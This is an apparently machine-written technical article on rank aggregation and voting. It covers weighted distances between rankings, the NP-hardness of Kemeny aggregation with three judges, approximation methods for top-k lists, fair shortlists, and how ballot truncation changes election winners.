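Vigna tested the index on about four million pages of the English Wikipedia, ranked by five measures of importance. Two of the measures, the number of incoming links and Google's PageRank, produce nearly the same top 20. Their plain Kendall correlation is only 0.75, because the order of millions of obscure pages is mostly noise, but their weighted index is 0.95. Another measure, closeness, puts almost isolated pages at the top. Closeness and a corrected version of it have a plain correlation of 0.92 but a weighted index of 0.28. In both cases the weighted index better reflects how similar the top 20s are.

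### What each ranking would pick from every menu

Position weights can also come from the choices a ranking implies. A ranking's choice from a *menu*, a set of two or more alternatives, is the highest-ranked item in that menu. The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of two-item menus on which their choices differ. The *k-wise Kemeny rule* in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* counts the differences over all menus of up to k items and returns the ranking with the fewest total differences from the judges' rankings.

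Including larger menus gives more weight to the top of a ranking, because a highly ranked item is chosen from more of them. The rankings *a b c* and *b a c* choose different items from the menus {*a b*} and {*a b c*}, so swapping the top two items gives a distance of 2. Swapping the bottom two gives a distance of 1, since *a b c* and *a c b* differ only on {*b c*}.

For the 100 judges above, the Kemeny ranking *b c a* goes against 146 of the judges' picks from pairs. But 97 judges would pick something other than *b* from the full menu, which brings the ranking's total to 243. The ranking *a b c* goes against 150 picks from pairs and 51 from the full menu, for a total of 201, which is the lowest. In simulations with 50 random ballots over 18 alternatives, counting larger menus also reduced the average number of tied consensus rankings, from 19.7 with pairs alone to 1.5 with menus of every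 size.

Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024), in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance Axioms, Aggregation, and Approximation*, add weights to the menus and the items:

$$d(r,r')=\sum_{S}\beta_{|S|}\,\big(\mu(x_S)+\mu(y_S)\big)$$

The sum runs over the menus S from which the rankings r and r′ pick different items, $x_S$ and $y_S$. The weight β depends only on the size of the menu, and μ is the weight of an item. If β is nonzero only for menus of two items and all items have the same weight, the sum is the Kendall distance, up to a constant factor.

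Three axioms characterise the distance:

1. If two rankings differ on more than one pair, some third ranking lies between them, and the distances to it add up to the whole distance.
2. If swapping one pair of neighbours costs three times as much in places 1 and 2 as in places 5 and 6, the same ratio holds for every other pair.
3. At any given place, the cost of a swap is the sum of a contribution from each of the two items.

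The distance also equals the smallest total weight of neighbour swaps that turn one ranking into the other, which links it to Farnoud and Milenkovic's distance. With n items of equal weight, swapping the items in places m and m + 1 changes the pick only from menus that contain both items and nothing ranked above them. There are $2^{n-m-1}$ such menus, so if menus of every size count equally, the weight of a swap doubles with each place up the list. The next table compares this with the other measures for ten items.

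| Measure | Cost of a swap in places 1–2, relative to places 9–10 |
|---|---|
| Kendall distance | 1 |
| Vigna's index | 7 |
| Menus of two or three items | 9 |
| Rank-biased overlap, θ = 0.9 | 21 |
| Menus of every size | 256 |
| Rank-biased overlap, θ = 0.5 | 2,304 |

Counting every menu equally sounds neutral, but it is one of the steepest schemes in the table.

Aveni and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind respects Condorcet winners only if menus of three or more items have no weight. In the example, *b* loses first place once the full menu has more than about 9% of the weight of a pair. The rule still meets a weaker condition, that any alternative ranked first by at least half the judges is among the winners.

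Item weights affect the consensus less than position weights do. If the distance between rankings depends only on which pairs they order differently, item weights never change which item of a pair the majority prefers, so they can change the consensus only when majorities form a cycle or tie. Suppose three judges submit *a b c*, *c a b* and *b c a*, and *c* weighs more than the others. The consensus is *b c a*, because it overrides only the majority for *a* over *b*, the one pair without *c*.

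Finding the best ranking is as hard as for Kemeny's rule, but Aveni and colleagues show that a weighted footrule, which is easy to minimise, gives a consensus whose total distance is at most twice the lowest possible, or 1.5 times if all menus count equally. These bounds assume equal item weights and loosen when the weights are unequal. A second method places any majority favourites, finds the best items for the next few places and orders the rest arbitrarily. With equal weights on menus and items, nine places are enough to guarantee a total within 10% of the best, however long the list. But the running time grows with the tenth power of the number of alternatives, so the result is theoretical.

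### Points by place

A *scoring rule* gives an item a fixed number of points for each place. The difference in points between two neighbouring places is a position weight. Borda's position weights are all equal, while plurality voting's only nonzero weight is between first and second place. Suppose first place is worth 1 point, second place s and third place 0 for the 100 judges. Then *a* scores 49, *b* scores 3 + 97s and *c* scores 48 + 3s. Item *a* wins if s is below 1/3, *c* wins if s is between 1/3 and 0.479, and *b* wins if s is above 0.479, which includes Borda's s = 1/2.

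Scoring rules seem to have nothing to do with distances, but Viappiani (2015), in *Characterization of Scoring Rules with Distances*, derives them from one. Let W(q) be the points for place q. The *positional Spearman distance* between two rankings takes the difference in points that each item earns under them, squares it and adds up:

$$d(r,r')=\sum_x\big(W(r(x))-W(r'(x))\big)^2$$

Here r(x) is the place of item x. Expanding the square leaves two sums that are the same for every ranking, and a term $-2\sum_x W(r(x))\,W(r'(x))$. Summing this term over the judges gives −2 times the sum, over all items, of the item's total score multiplied by the points for its place in the consensus. This is lowest when the items with the highest totals take the places with the most points, which is the order that the scoring rule returns. The argument holds only if every place has a different number of points,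 so it does not cover plurality.

This distance violates the triangle inequality, and Viappiani shows that no metric could replace it. Suppose one judge ranks *a b c* and another ranks *c a b*. Borda's method then selects only *a c b*. Under a metric, the distances from *a c b* to the judges' two rankings add up to at least the distance between those rankings. The ranking *a b c* already achieves that total, so *a c b* could at best tie with it.

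Position weights need care when a list is incomplete, because an item's place in the list may differ from its place in a full ranking. If all completions of the list are equally likely, an item listed first of three has an expected place of 2.75 among ten and a 30% chance of being first. Viappiani averages the item's points over all completions, so under plurality it receives 0.3 of a vote.

Viappiani also defines *biased scoring rules*, which multiply an item's score by a constant or add a bonus to it. Unlike an item weight, which increases the penalty for misplacing the item in either direction, a bonus only pushes the item up.

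### Choosing the weights

Position weights are best based on how the ranking will be used. Suppose a department ranks applicants and offers the job to the highest one who will still take it, and each is independently unavailable with probability u, as in a model by Tyler Lu and Craig Boutilier. Swapping the applicants in places m and m + 1 matters only if both are available and everyone above them is not, which has probability $u^{m-1}(1-u)^2$. With u = 0.3, each place has 30% of the weight of the one above it, and no separate judgement is needed about how much the top should count.

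Even then, someone has to decide what counts as an error. This model minimises the expected number of judges whose favourite available applicant does not get the offer. For the 100 judges, it produces the ranking *a b c* unless u is above 92%, although 51 of them put *a* last. A committee that would rather avoid appointing someone most members oppose would do better to compare applicants in pairs and accept *b*.

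Matching the weights to how the rankings will be used can increase the benefit, as in Viappiani's test with sushi preferences from 5,000 people. The test sorted people into five groups and recommended to each group its highest-ranked sushi in stock, with each kind in stock half the time. A person's benefit halved with each place down their own list. Using those same weights to form the groups and their rankings gave an average benefit of 5.47, against 4.40 with Borda's weights. The comparison favours the matched weights because they also define the benefit, so it measures the gain for someone who knows the right weights rather than guessing them.

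An election usually has no such use to measure, and the example of the 100 judges shows that the weights alone can decide who wins. The weights should therefore be written into the rules before anyone sees a ballot.

Item weights are harder to justify in aggregation. They suit an evaluator who compares a search engine's results with known relevance scores, but anyone who already knows how relevant each page is could sort by relevance without the judges. Item weights also treat alternatives unequally, which would be unacceptable in an election. A company that combines rankings for its customers may have reasons to favour some items, such as sponsored links or products that are cheaper to supply, and its customers have good reason to want to know about this.

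## Computing a consensus from partial and weighted lists

Once the user has chosen the weights and the convention for unlisted items, the next step is to find the ranking with the lowest total. Trying every order works for a handful of items, but 20 items have about 2.4 billion billion orders. A better method finds the best order for each group of items, starting with the smallest groups. For each group, it tries each member in last place, with the others ahead of it in the best order already found for them. Twenty items form only about a million groups, which a laptop handles easily, but 40 form about a trillion.

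No known method for the Kemeny rule avoids this kind of explosion on every input. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the input's size would yield similarly fast methods for thousands of other problems. People have looked for such methods for decades without success.

### Three judges are enough to make it hard

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that the Kemeny rule is NP-hard when the number of judges is unlimited. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* showed in 2001 that it is NP-hard even with four judges, or any larger even number, and Georg Bachmeier and colleagues later proved the same for seven judges and every larger odd number. With one or two judges, a Kemeny ranking is easy to find. With two, either judge's list is a Kemeny ranking, because each pair they disagree on adds 1 to the total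 disagreement whichever way the consensus orders it. These results left the cases of three and five judges open.

In July 2026, Peters proved that three judges are enough, and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* gave an independent proof. The result for five follows, because adding two judges with opposite rankings leaves every margin unchanged. OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found Peters's construction in about four hours, starting from one it had found earlier for five judges. Peters then simplified it with further help from AI models and verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

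The construction starts from three judges who submit *a e f b c d*, *b d f a c e* and *c d e a b f*. The judges split 2–1 on every pair. The majority prefers the earlier letter, except that *d* beats *a*, *e* beats *b* and *f* beats *c*. These majorities form the cycles *a b d*, *b c e* and *c d f*, no two of which share a pair. Any ranking must override at least one majority in each cycle, and therefore at least three in total. Only *a b c d e f* and *d a e b f c* override exactly three, so they are the only Kemeny rankings.

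Peters uses this tie to encode a choice in the NP-hard *maximum cut* problem, where the task is to divide the points of a network into a left and a right group so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point gets its own copy of the six items. The order *a b c d e f* puts the point in the left group, and *d a e b f c* puts it in the right. To keep any other order from being optimal, Peters replaces each of the six items with a large block of M items.

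Each link adds two items. The first adds M less to the Kemeny total if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the second adds M less if at least one end is on the right. Both reductions occur only when the ends are on opposite sides, so a link between the groups lowers the total by M more than a link within a group. The lowest total therefore gives the size of the largest cut. The most delicate step is showing that three judges' lists can produce all the majorities the construction needs.

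*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* also shows that the problem is easy if more than two-thirds of the judges support the majority side of every pair. The majorities then cannot form a cycle, so they give the Kemeny ranking directly. This is because each judge can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, which limits their average support to two-thirds. If the guaranteed support is two-thirds or less, the problem is NP-hard. With four judges, the problem is therefore easy if every pair splits at least 3–1, but hard if pairs can split 2–2.

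The easy half of this result also holds for weighted judges, but it can fail for partial lists if support is measured as a share of only the judges who compared the pair. Suppose three judges have each seen only two items and list *a b*, *b c* and *c a*. Each pair has unanimous support from the one judge who compared it, but the majorities form a cycle.

Computing a Kemeny ranking can be NP-hard even when the lists are short. If every judge names one favourite and places the others below it, sorting the items by number of mentions gives the Kemeny ranking. But Ailon proved that the problem is NP-hard when every judge names two. It is also NP-hard when each judge ranks only two items and leaves the others out, because each list adds a single arc to the majority graph and any graph can arise.

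### Approximate rankings from top-k lists

An approximation method has *factor* 2 if its ranking's total is never more than twice the lowest possible. Mathieu and Mauras illustrate several such methods on four weighted top-4 lists over eight items:

| Weight | List |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 5 1 7 |
| 0.2 | 3 1 4 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 1 5 2 |
| 0.4 | 6 1 2 3 |

They count disagreements as under the open-tail convention, and the lowest possible total is 5.1.

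| Method | Ranking | Total | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 5.1 | 1 |
| Sort by score, reorder the top four | 1 2 3 5 4 6 7 8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Footrule matching | 4 1 2 3 5 6 7 8 | 5.8 | 2 |
| Group by score, sort by average place | 1 3 5 2 6 4 7 8 | 5.8 | about 26, on average |
| RepeatChoice, one possible draw | 4 1 5 2 6 3 7 8 | 5.9 | 2, on average |
| Sort by average place | 6 4 1 3 5 2 7 8 | 6.3 | none |

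Ailon's *RepeatChoice* draws a list at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies its order. It then draws another list to order the items that are still tied, and so on. The draw in the table starts with the list of weight 0.3, which gives 4 1 5 2. The list of weight 0.4 then adds 6 and 3, and the list of weight 0.1 adds 7.

The first list drawn that orders a pair of items determines their order in the result. The weight on items 2 and 3 splits 0.7–0.3, so the method returns the majority order with probability 70%, and the expected cost is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, against a minimum of 0.3. For any split, the expected cost is at most twice the smaller weight, which gives an approximation factor of 2. In this example, the total cost averages 5.96 over all draws. The method never puts item 1 first, although item 1 is the Condorcet winner, because no judge ranks it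 first.

Ailon's other method has an approximation factor of 3/2. It first solves a *linear program*, an optimization problem that computers can solve quickly because its variables may be fractions. The solution gives each pair of items a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly one should precede the other. The method then picks a random item, places every other item above or below it with probabilities based on these numbers, and repeats this separately for the items above and the items below.

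### Matching items to places

Minimizing the footrule distance is much easier than minimizing the Kendall distance. The footrule adds up how far each item moves, so the distance an item contributes depends only on its own place, not on where the others go. Finding the best ranking is then a matching problem, in which items are paired with places to give the smallest total distance. Standard algorithms solve it in time proportional to the cube of the number of items.

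For top-k lists, Mathieu and Mauras complete each list by adding its unlisted items at the end, in the order of the consensus. No unlisted item then ranks lower in the consensus than on the completed list, so only listed items can move down from the completed list to the consensus. Since items move down by the same total distance as they move up, the total distance moved is twice the sum of the listed items' downward moves.

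Item 4, for example, is first on the list of weight 0.3 and third on the list of weight 0.2. Putting it fourth gives a penalty of 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.1 before doubling, and putting it first gives none. Item 1 has no penalty in first or second place, because it is never above second on any list. The matching therefore puts item 4 first and item 1 second, unlike the Kemeny rule.

The guarantee follows from the equivalence of the two distances, since the footrule is between one and two times the Kendall distance. Let r be the ranking from the matching and r* the Kemeny ranking. Then

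$$K(r)\ \le\ F(r)\ \le\ F(r^*)\ \le\ 2K(r^*)$$

where K and F are the weighted totals of the Kendall and footrule distances. The middle step holds because r has the lowest footrule total. In the example, the four numbers are 5.8, 8.6, 10.2 and 10.2.

Judges' weights do not affect the argument, since they multiply both distances. On complete lists, the argument also works with position weights like Kumar and Vassilvitskii's, because the weighted distance an item moves still depends only on its start and end positions. It does not work with their item weights, because an item's movement then depends on which other items rank above it.

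### How often an item appears, and how high

Mathieu and Mauras define an item's *score* as the total weight of the lists that include it. Sorting by score alone can fail badly. If 999 judges list item 1 and then item 2, and one judge lists only item 2, then item 2 has the higher score, and putting it first contradicts 999 judges instead of one. Sorting by average place can fail just as badly. If 999 judges list only item 1, and one judge lists item 2 and then item 1, then item 2 has the better average place because the only judge who lists it puts it first.

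Combining the two measures avoids both failures. The method sorts the items into groups with similar scores, using partly random boundaries, and then sorts each group by average place. In the example, one choice of boundaries gives the groups {1, 2, 3, 5}, {4, 6}, {7} and {8}, in that order. The method has a constant approximation factor, but it is large, about 26.

When every list has k items, a simpler method does better. It sorts all items by score and then finds the best order for the first m of them exactly, leaving the rest as they are. To get within a factor of 1 + ε, it needs

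$$m=\Big\lceil\Big(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)(k-1)\Big\rceil$$

The scores in the example put items 1, 3, 2 and 5 first, followed by 4, 6, 7 and 8. Reordering the first four gives the order 1, 2, 3, 5, with a total of 5.5. The only remaining error is that item 5 is above item 4. Reordering the first six gives the best total, 5.1.

Sorting by score works for the lower places because misplacing an item there adds little to a cost that no ranking can avoid. Suppose each judge lists four items and an item finishes in place 20. The ranking puts 19 items above it, but a judge who lists it puts at most three above it, so the ranking contradicts that judge on at least 16 pairs. The method can make mistakes only in the order of two listed items, and each list has at most three such pairs that include this item.

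The method is practical only for short lists if the result must be within 10% of the optimum. For top-3 lists, this requires reordering the first 22 items, which means working through about four million groups of items. For top-10 lists, it requires reordering the first 99, which is impossible in practice. Getting within a factor of 2 for top-10 lists requires reordering only the first 18.

For top lists of any length, Mathieu and Mauras group the items by score and order each group with an *approximation scheme*, a method that gets as close to the optimum as the user wants. Mathieu and Warren Schudy had designed the scheme for complete rankings. This settled a question that Ailon had left open, but the running time rises so steeply with the required accuracy that the result is theoretical. The scheme requires the total weight of the judges who order a pair to be similar for every pair. Grouping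 by score ensures this, because every list that includes either item orders the pair. Grouping would not ensure it under the missing convention, because two items that many judges list may never appear on the same list.

The convention also affects what a factor means. Under tied last, each list in the example adds a fixed 3 to every strict ranking's total, for its six pairs of unlisted items. The best total becomes 8.1, and sorting by average place gives 9.3. The rankings are the same, but sorting by average place is now 15% above the best instead of 24%.

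Other fast methods use only the pairwise table. Copeland's method ranks the alternatives by how many pairwise majorities they win. It has factor 4 for complete rankings and factor 9 for any table in which the two sides of each pair add up to 1. Sorting by the total support against each alternative has factor 5 for such tables, but it can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. Phung and Hamel extend both methods, with the same factors, to tables in which experts later fix some pairs. If no judge compared a pair, its two sides do not add up to 1. Entering 0.5 on each side makes them add up to 1, but it raises every total and so weakens the guarantee.

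### When the output is a top-k list

A user who needs only the ten best items can make the output itself a top-k list, with the remaining items tied at the end. Romano and colleagues show that the problem then has two parts, choosing the k items and ordering them. Write $c_{ij}$ for the entries of the combined input matrix and $\gamma_a$ for the total of column a, which measures how strongly the judges support placing other items above or level with a. The best list maximises

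$$-\sum_{s}\gamma_{a_s}+\sum_{s<t}c_{a_s a_t}$$

where $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the listed items in order. The first sum depends only on which items are on the list, and the second also on their order. If the judges' rankings have no ties, $-\gamma_a$ is the number of comparisons that a wins minus the number it loses, which ranks the items as Borda does.

The four lists above give these column totals:

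| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column total | −4.8 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The best top-3 list is 1 2 3, with a value of 6.4 from the column totals and 1.8 from the order, or 8.2. Items 1, 3 and 4 have the three lowest totals, but the list 1 3 4 has a value of 6.8 + 1.2 = 8.0. The order adds more to 1 2 3 because item 2 loses unanimously to item 1 and beats item 3 by 0.4. Item 2's loss to item 1 counts against it in the column totals, but not against a list that puts item 1 above it. The best top-2 list is 1 3, so going from two items to three inserts item 2 in the middle. A user therefore cannot get the best shorter list by cutting a longer one.

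As the number of alternatives grows, the column totals matter more, because each listed item is compared with many unlisted items and only k − 1 listed ones. Most items can therefore be ruled out in advance. An item's contribution to a list's value has upper and lower limits that depend on its most and least favourable comparisons with other items that could be on the list. If its upper limit is below the lower limits of k other items, it cannot be on the best list.

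If at most 22 candidates remain, Romano and colleagues find the best list exactly by working through groups of candidates, as in the method for 20 alternatives. For the Eurovision juries, 15 to 19 songs remained in each show and the calculation took at most 0.1 seconds. For the top ten of all 3,706 films under the missing convention, it took about 1.5 seconds. For the 613 conference papers, no more candidates remained than there were places in the top-5 and top-10 lists, but 23 remained for the top-20 list, one over the limit.

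Akbari's consensus top-100 lists of American universities combine four published rankings and involve at least 100 candidates each, far beyond this limit. The ordering problem is also NP-hard with just four rankings. Lists of this size need a heuristic or an exact method that can break the problem into parts.

### BOLT

*BOLT*, the heuristic of Romano and colleagues, handles complete rankings, top-k lists and outputs with a fixed number of tied groups. It starts from several rough rankings, including a Borda-type ranking, a Copeland ranking and the judges' own lists. If ties are unrestricted, it moves one item at a time, either to a position between two groups or into an existing group, as long as this improves the result. It then finds the best way to divide the items into tied groups without changing their order. It repeats both steps until neither improves the result.

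Moving a single item changes the group sizes, so when the output must have groups of fixed sizes, BOLT instead exchanges two items, or moves an item to another group and shifts one item along from each group in between.

Romano and colleagues compared BOLT with optima that an exact method had certified. BOLT found the optimum in 72 of 83 problems, most simulated and the rest real, and came very close in the others. It did worse on simulated problems in which judges reported many ties and often disagreed, finding 433 of 733 certified optima. Its success rate was 99% with 50 items and judges who mostly agreed, and 7% with 100 items and judges who ranked almost at random.

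With 229 universities and ten rankings, BOLT took 0.56 seconds to find a consensus ranking whose total distance was two points above the optimum. A competing method reached the optimum in 8,698 seconds, about two and a half hours. With 1,173 universities and 19 rankings, BOLT took 40 seconds to find a ranking whose total distance was about 2% lower than that of the best published solution, but the exact method could not certify an optimum.

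### Fair top-k lists

A hiring committee may require that its shortlist contain applicants from several groups. Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Aggregation*, take complete rankings as input and look for a top-k list in which each group's share of the places falls between a given minimum and maximum. They measure distance by the footrule, with unlisted items in place k + 1, and show how to find the best such list in polynomial time.

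The method again starts from a matching of items to places. Adding group limits usually makes this approach fail, because the linear program can put half an applicant in one place and half in another, and rounding these fractions can break the limits. Here the program always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. Each applicant belongs to one group, so the limits form a simple hierarchy of items within groups, and Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the constraints are totally unimodular, a property that guarantees a whole-number solution.

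A complete ranking whose first k places must meet the limits is harder to compute. One method has an approximation factor of 2, where the previous best was 3. It finds a fair top-k list and then matches the remaining items to the remaining places. Under the Kendall distance, its factor is 4, which is weaker than the factor of 2 for an existing method, but in experiments its rankings were close to that method's and sometimes better. Since a judge's weight only multiplies that judge's distance from the consensus, the method for top-k lists also works with weighted judges.

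### Splitting the problem

Exact methods for the Kemeny rule usually use *integer programming*, which optimizes over variables that must be whole numbers. Each ordered pair gets a variable that is 1 if the consensus puts the first item above the second and 0 otherwise. Constraints forbid the consensus from putting x above y, y above z and z above x for any three items. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs and 323,400 such constraints, and with 500 items there are about 41 million constraints. Romano and colleagues therefore start without them and add only those that the current solution breaks.

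The most effective way to reduce the work is to split the items into groups that can be ranked separately. In 1998, Michel Truchon showed that if a set of items splits into two groups and every item in the first beats every item in the second by a strict majority, every Kemeny ranking puts the first group above the second. In the example with four lists, item 1 beats all the others, items 2 to 6 all beat items 7 and 8, and item 7 beats item 8. Only the order of items 2 to 6 remains to be found, which leaves 120 possible rankings instead of 40,320.

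Further rules settle individual pairs within a group. Item 3 beats item 4 by 0.4 in the example. Suppose a Kemeny ranking nevertheless put 4 above 3, perhaps with some of items 2, 5 and 6 in between. We could correct this by either raising 3 to just above 4 or lowering 4 to just below 3. Each move gains 0.4 on the pair but also reverses comparisons with any items in between.

| Item in between | Loss from raising 3 | Loss from lowering 4 | Average |
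|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average loss is at most 0.35, whichever items are in between, so at least one of the two moves improves the ranking. Every Kemeny ranking therefore puts 3 above 4. By the same argument, 4 is above 5, so 3 is also above 5. This leaves 20 of the 120 orders.

Robin Milosz and Sylvie Hamel introduced this kind of test in 2020, with equal weight on the two moves. In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, Phung and Hamel (2025) choose the best weight for each pair, which settles more pairs. Each settled pair leaves fewer items that could lie between others, so they repeat the test until it settles nothing new. They then use the settled pairs to split the items into smaller groups.

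Missing comparisons can block one way of splitting the items into groups but help another. If we treated items left off the four lists as missing, 12 of the 28 pairs would have no comparison. Item 8 would have none and could go anywhere, so Truchon's criterion would find no split. But a user who needs only one Kemeny ranking can also split along the graph's arcs, because two items need to stay in the same group only if a majority cycle connects them. Item 6 then comes first because nothing beats it, items 1 to 5 form one group, and item 7 follows. Removing arcs can only break cycles, so sparse data can make this split finer.

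A positive weight on a pair never changes which item wins, so it leaves both kinds of split as they were. It does affect the test for individual pairs. Doubling the weight on items 3 and 4 makes their order easier to settle. Doubling the weight on items 2 and 3 instead raises item 2's average loss to 0.45, so the test no longer settles the order of 3 and 4. A very large weight on a pair therefore makes that pair easier to settle but can make others harder. Weights on judges can reverse majorities. If a judge with a complete list has more than half the weight, no cycles remain and the items split completely.

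### Sizes and times

Phung and Hamel tested their rules on simulated panels of ten judges who each ranked 500 items. The next table shows the average size of the largest group that remained.

| Chance that a judge orders two neighbours correctly | Largest group, majorities alone | Largest group, with settled pairs | Seconds to settle pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 27 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 56% | 58 | 17 | 0.9 |
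| 54% | 206 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 53% | 484 | 100 | 7.0 |
| 51% | 500 | 496 | 2.1 |

An integer program can easily handle a group of 30, so 500 items are manageable even with ten judges who are only slightly better than chance on neighbouring items. In the last row, the judges are nearly random and the rules have almost no effect. With 100 items, the rules made the solving step 100 to 1,000 times faster on average for judges in the middle of this range, but only about 1.5 to 6 times faster for nearly random ones.

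Phung and Hamel tested their method on the complete rankings in PrefLib, a public library of real preference data. It exceeded its 300-second solving limit on only four datasets, each of which had a group of more than 200 items under majorities alone. Most of the datasets with over 80 items had levels of agreement in the range where the rules work best.

Allowing ties in the output makes the exact calculation slower. Romano and colleagues solved 3,600 simulated problems with 10 to 50 items in at most 26 seconds each when the consensus could not contain ties. With ties allowed, two real datasets with 170 and 351 items took 71 seconds and 37 minutes, respectively. Solving time also depends on the form of the output. For 50 items and 100 judges, they certified all ten top-5 lists in about a second each, but only seven of ten consensus rankings with exactly five groups in ten minutes.

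When judges disagree strongly, many rankings can have almost the same total distance from the judges' lists and still differ noticeably from each other. In a study in which nine participants sorted 33 statements into a grid with fixed column sizes, Romano and colleagues found the exact consensus in about five minutes. BOLT took 0.25 seconds to find a ranking whose total distance was within six points of the minimum, but its correlation with the exact consensus was only 0.875.

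## How shorter ballots change the winner

The length of the lists collected from judges can decide the consensus. In this example, three judges rank *a b c d*, two rank *b c d a* and two rank *c d a b*. The table shows the Borda totals when the organiser collects only each judge's top k and gives each unlisted alternative the mean of the points for the unfilled places.

| Length of lists | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Winner |
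|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 7 | *a* |
| k = 2 | 11 | 13 | 11.5 | 6.5 | *b* |
| k = 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 | *c* |

Item *a* has the most first places, and *b* gains from three second places. Item *c* is the only one that nobody ranks last, but this does not show until the lists include third place. The pessimistic and optimistic versions of the count give the same three winners. The Kemeny rule under the open-tail convention puts *a* first at every length, although at k = 2 the ranking *a b c d* ties with *b c a d*.

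### Forced, voluntary and exhausted

*Instant runoff voting*, also called ranked-choice voting, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on it, and repeats until one candidate is left. Most research on ballot length concerns this rule, because cities that use it often limit how many candidates a voter may rank. Oakland allows three, and New York City allows five.

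In an election with 24 voters, three list *a d c*, four list only *a*, six only *b*, six only *c*, three list *d b* and two list *d c*. Candidate *d* has the fewest first places and is eliminated first.

| Names allowed | Votes after *d* goes | Votes after *a* goes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* 7, *b* 6, *c* 6 | – | *a* |
| 2 | *b* 9, *c* 8, *a* 7 | *b* 9, *c* 8 | *b* |
| 3 | *b* 9, *c* 8, *a* 7 | *c* 11, *b* 9 | *c* |

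When ballots are limited to two names, the seven ballots for *a* list no remaining candidates once *a* is eliminated. These *exhausted ballots* are not counted in the last round. Four are exhausted because the voters chose to list only *a* (*voluntary truncation*), and three because the limit cut off *c* (*forced truncation*). Exhaustion occurs only under rules that eliminate candidates, but both kinds of truncation can change the result under almost any rule.

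Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022), in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, prove that with m candidates, up to m − 1 of them can win as the limit on ballot length changes and the voters' preferences stay fixed. They also show that with four candidates, producing three different winners without relying on tie-breaking takes at least 24 voters. Any sequence of winners is possible as long as the winner at length h is not among the first h candidates eliminated when ballots are full. For example, one candidate can win at every odd length and another at every even length.

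The construction works like the example. Each elimination transfers just enough votes to put the next winner in front and the next loser in last place. When the limit is reached, the remaining ballots list no further names, so whoever is leading at that point wins.

It is harder to get many different winners by varying ballot length when voters and candidates sit on a left-to-right line and voters prefer candidates closer to them. The votes of the first candidate eliminated can then transfer only to that candidate's neighbours on the line, so an election with m ≥ 5 candidates cannot have m − 1 different winners. The largest possible number of different winners still grows at least as fast as the square root of m.

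### What simulations find

*Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* measures how often a rule picks the same winner from top-k lists as from complete ones. The simulated rankings are drawn from Mallows's model, where φ ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. The next table covers 500 judges and seven alternatives. The harmonic rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

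| Rule | φ = 0.9, top 1 | φ = 0.9, top 2 | φ = 1, top 1 | φ = 1, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 86.3% | 95.2% | 73.7% | 85.9% |
| Borda, averaged | 77.1% | 87.3% | 39.7% | 58.4% |
| Instant runoff | 76.3% | 84.6% | 46.8% | 58.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 74.9% | 86.2% | 38.5% | 51.9% |
| Minimax | 74.8% | 86.9% | 39.1% | 52.5% |
| Copeland | 72.6% | 83.8% | 31.9% | 42.5% |

Agreement among the judges matters most. At φ = 0.7, where a judge orders two neighbours in the shared ranking correctly only 59% of the time, one name per judge was enough for every rule in all 1,000 simulated profiles. At φ = 0.9, a larger panel helped, and Borda's success rate with one name per judge rose from 59% with 100 judges to 77% with 500. At φ = 1 there is no shared ranking, so extra judges made no difference.

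More alternatives require longer lists. With 20 alternatives, 2,000 judges and φ = 0.9, the harmonic rule needed lists of about six alternatives and the other rules about eight. Ruling out even a single Borda error in 1,000 profiles was harder, and took lists covering about 70% of the alternatives with 1,000 judges and 40% with 2,000. With random rankings, only complete lists were enough.

How much shorter ballots affect a rule depends on how much the rule uses the lower places. The harmonic rule gives those places little weight, so its results change little when they are missing. This is a weak reason to choose it, since plurality voting ignores every place but the first and is not affected by truncation at all.

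Stein (2023), in *Partially Informed Elections*, ran 112,000 simulated elections with four to seven candidates under four rules that illustrate the point. *Plurality with runoff* uses first places to choose two finalists and then compares them. *Bucklin* counts first places, then adds second places, then third, until someone has a majority. *Coombs* repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. The fourth is the Schulze method. Plurality with runoff kept its full-ballot winner in 86% of cases, Schulze and Bucklin in 82%, and Coombs in 79%. (Stein's conclusion calls the runoff the least resistant of the four, but the figures show the opposite.)

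Bucklin never changed its winner when ballots covered at least half the candidates, but it did worst of the four methods when they covered fewer. If every ballot names half the candidates, the average candidate appears on half the ballots, so someone must have a majority unless all the candidates are exactly tied. The count therefore almost never needs to go further. With four candidates and 100 voters ranking at random, Bucklin picked the same winner as it did with full ballots 44% of the time when ballots listed one name and 100% of the time when they listed two. The figures for Coombs were 48% and 64%.

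Some cases are much worse than these averages. With ten alternatives and top-3 lists, the pessimistic Borda count can elect an alternative even though another has 2.8 times its score on the full rankings. The truncated Copeland rule can elect an alternative that loses every pairwise vote on the full rankings. In simulations and in samples from a real Irish election, the losses were far smaller.

### What real elections show

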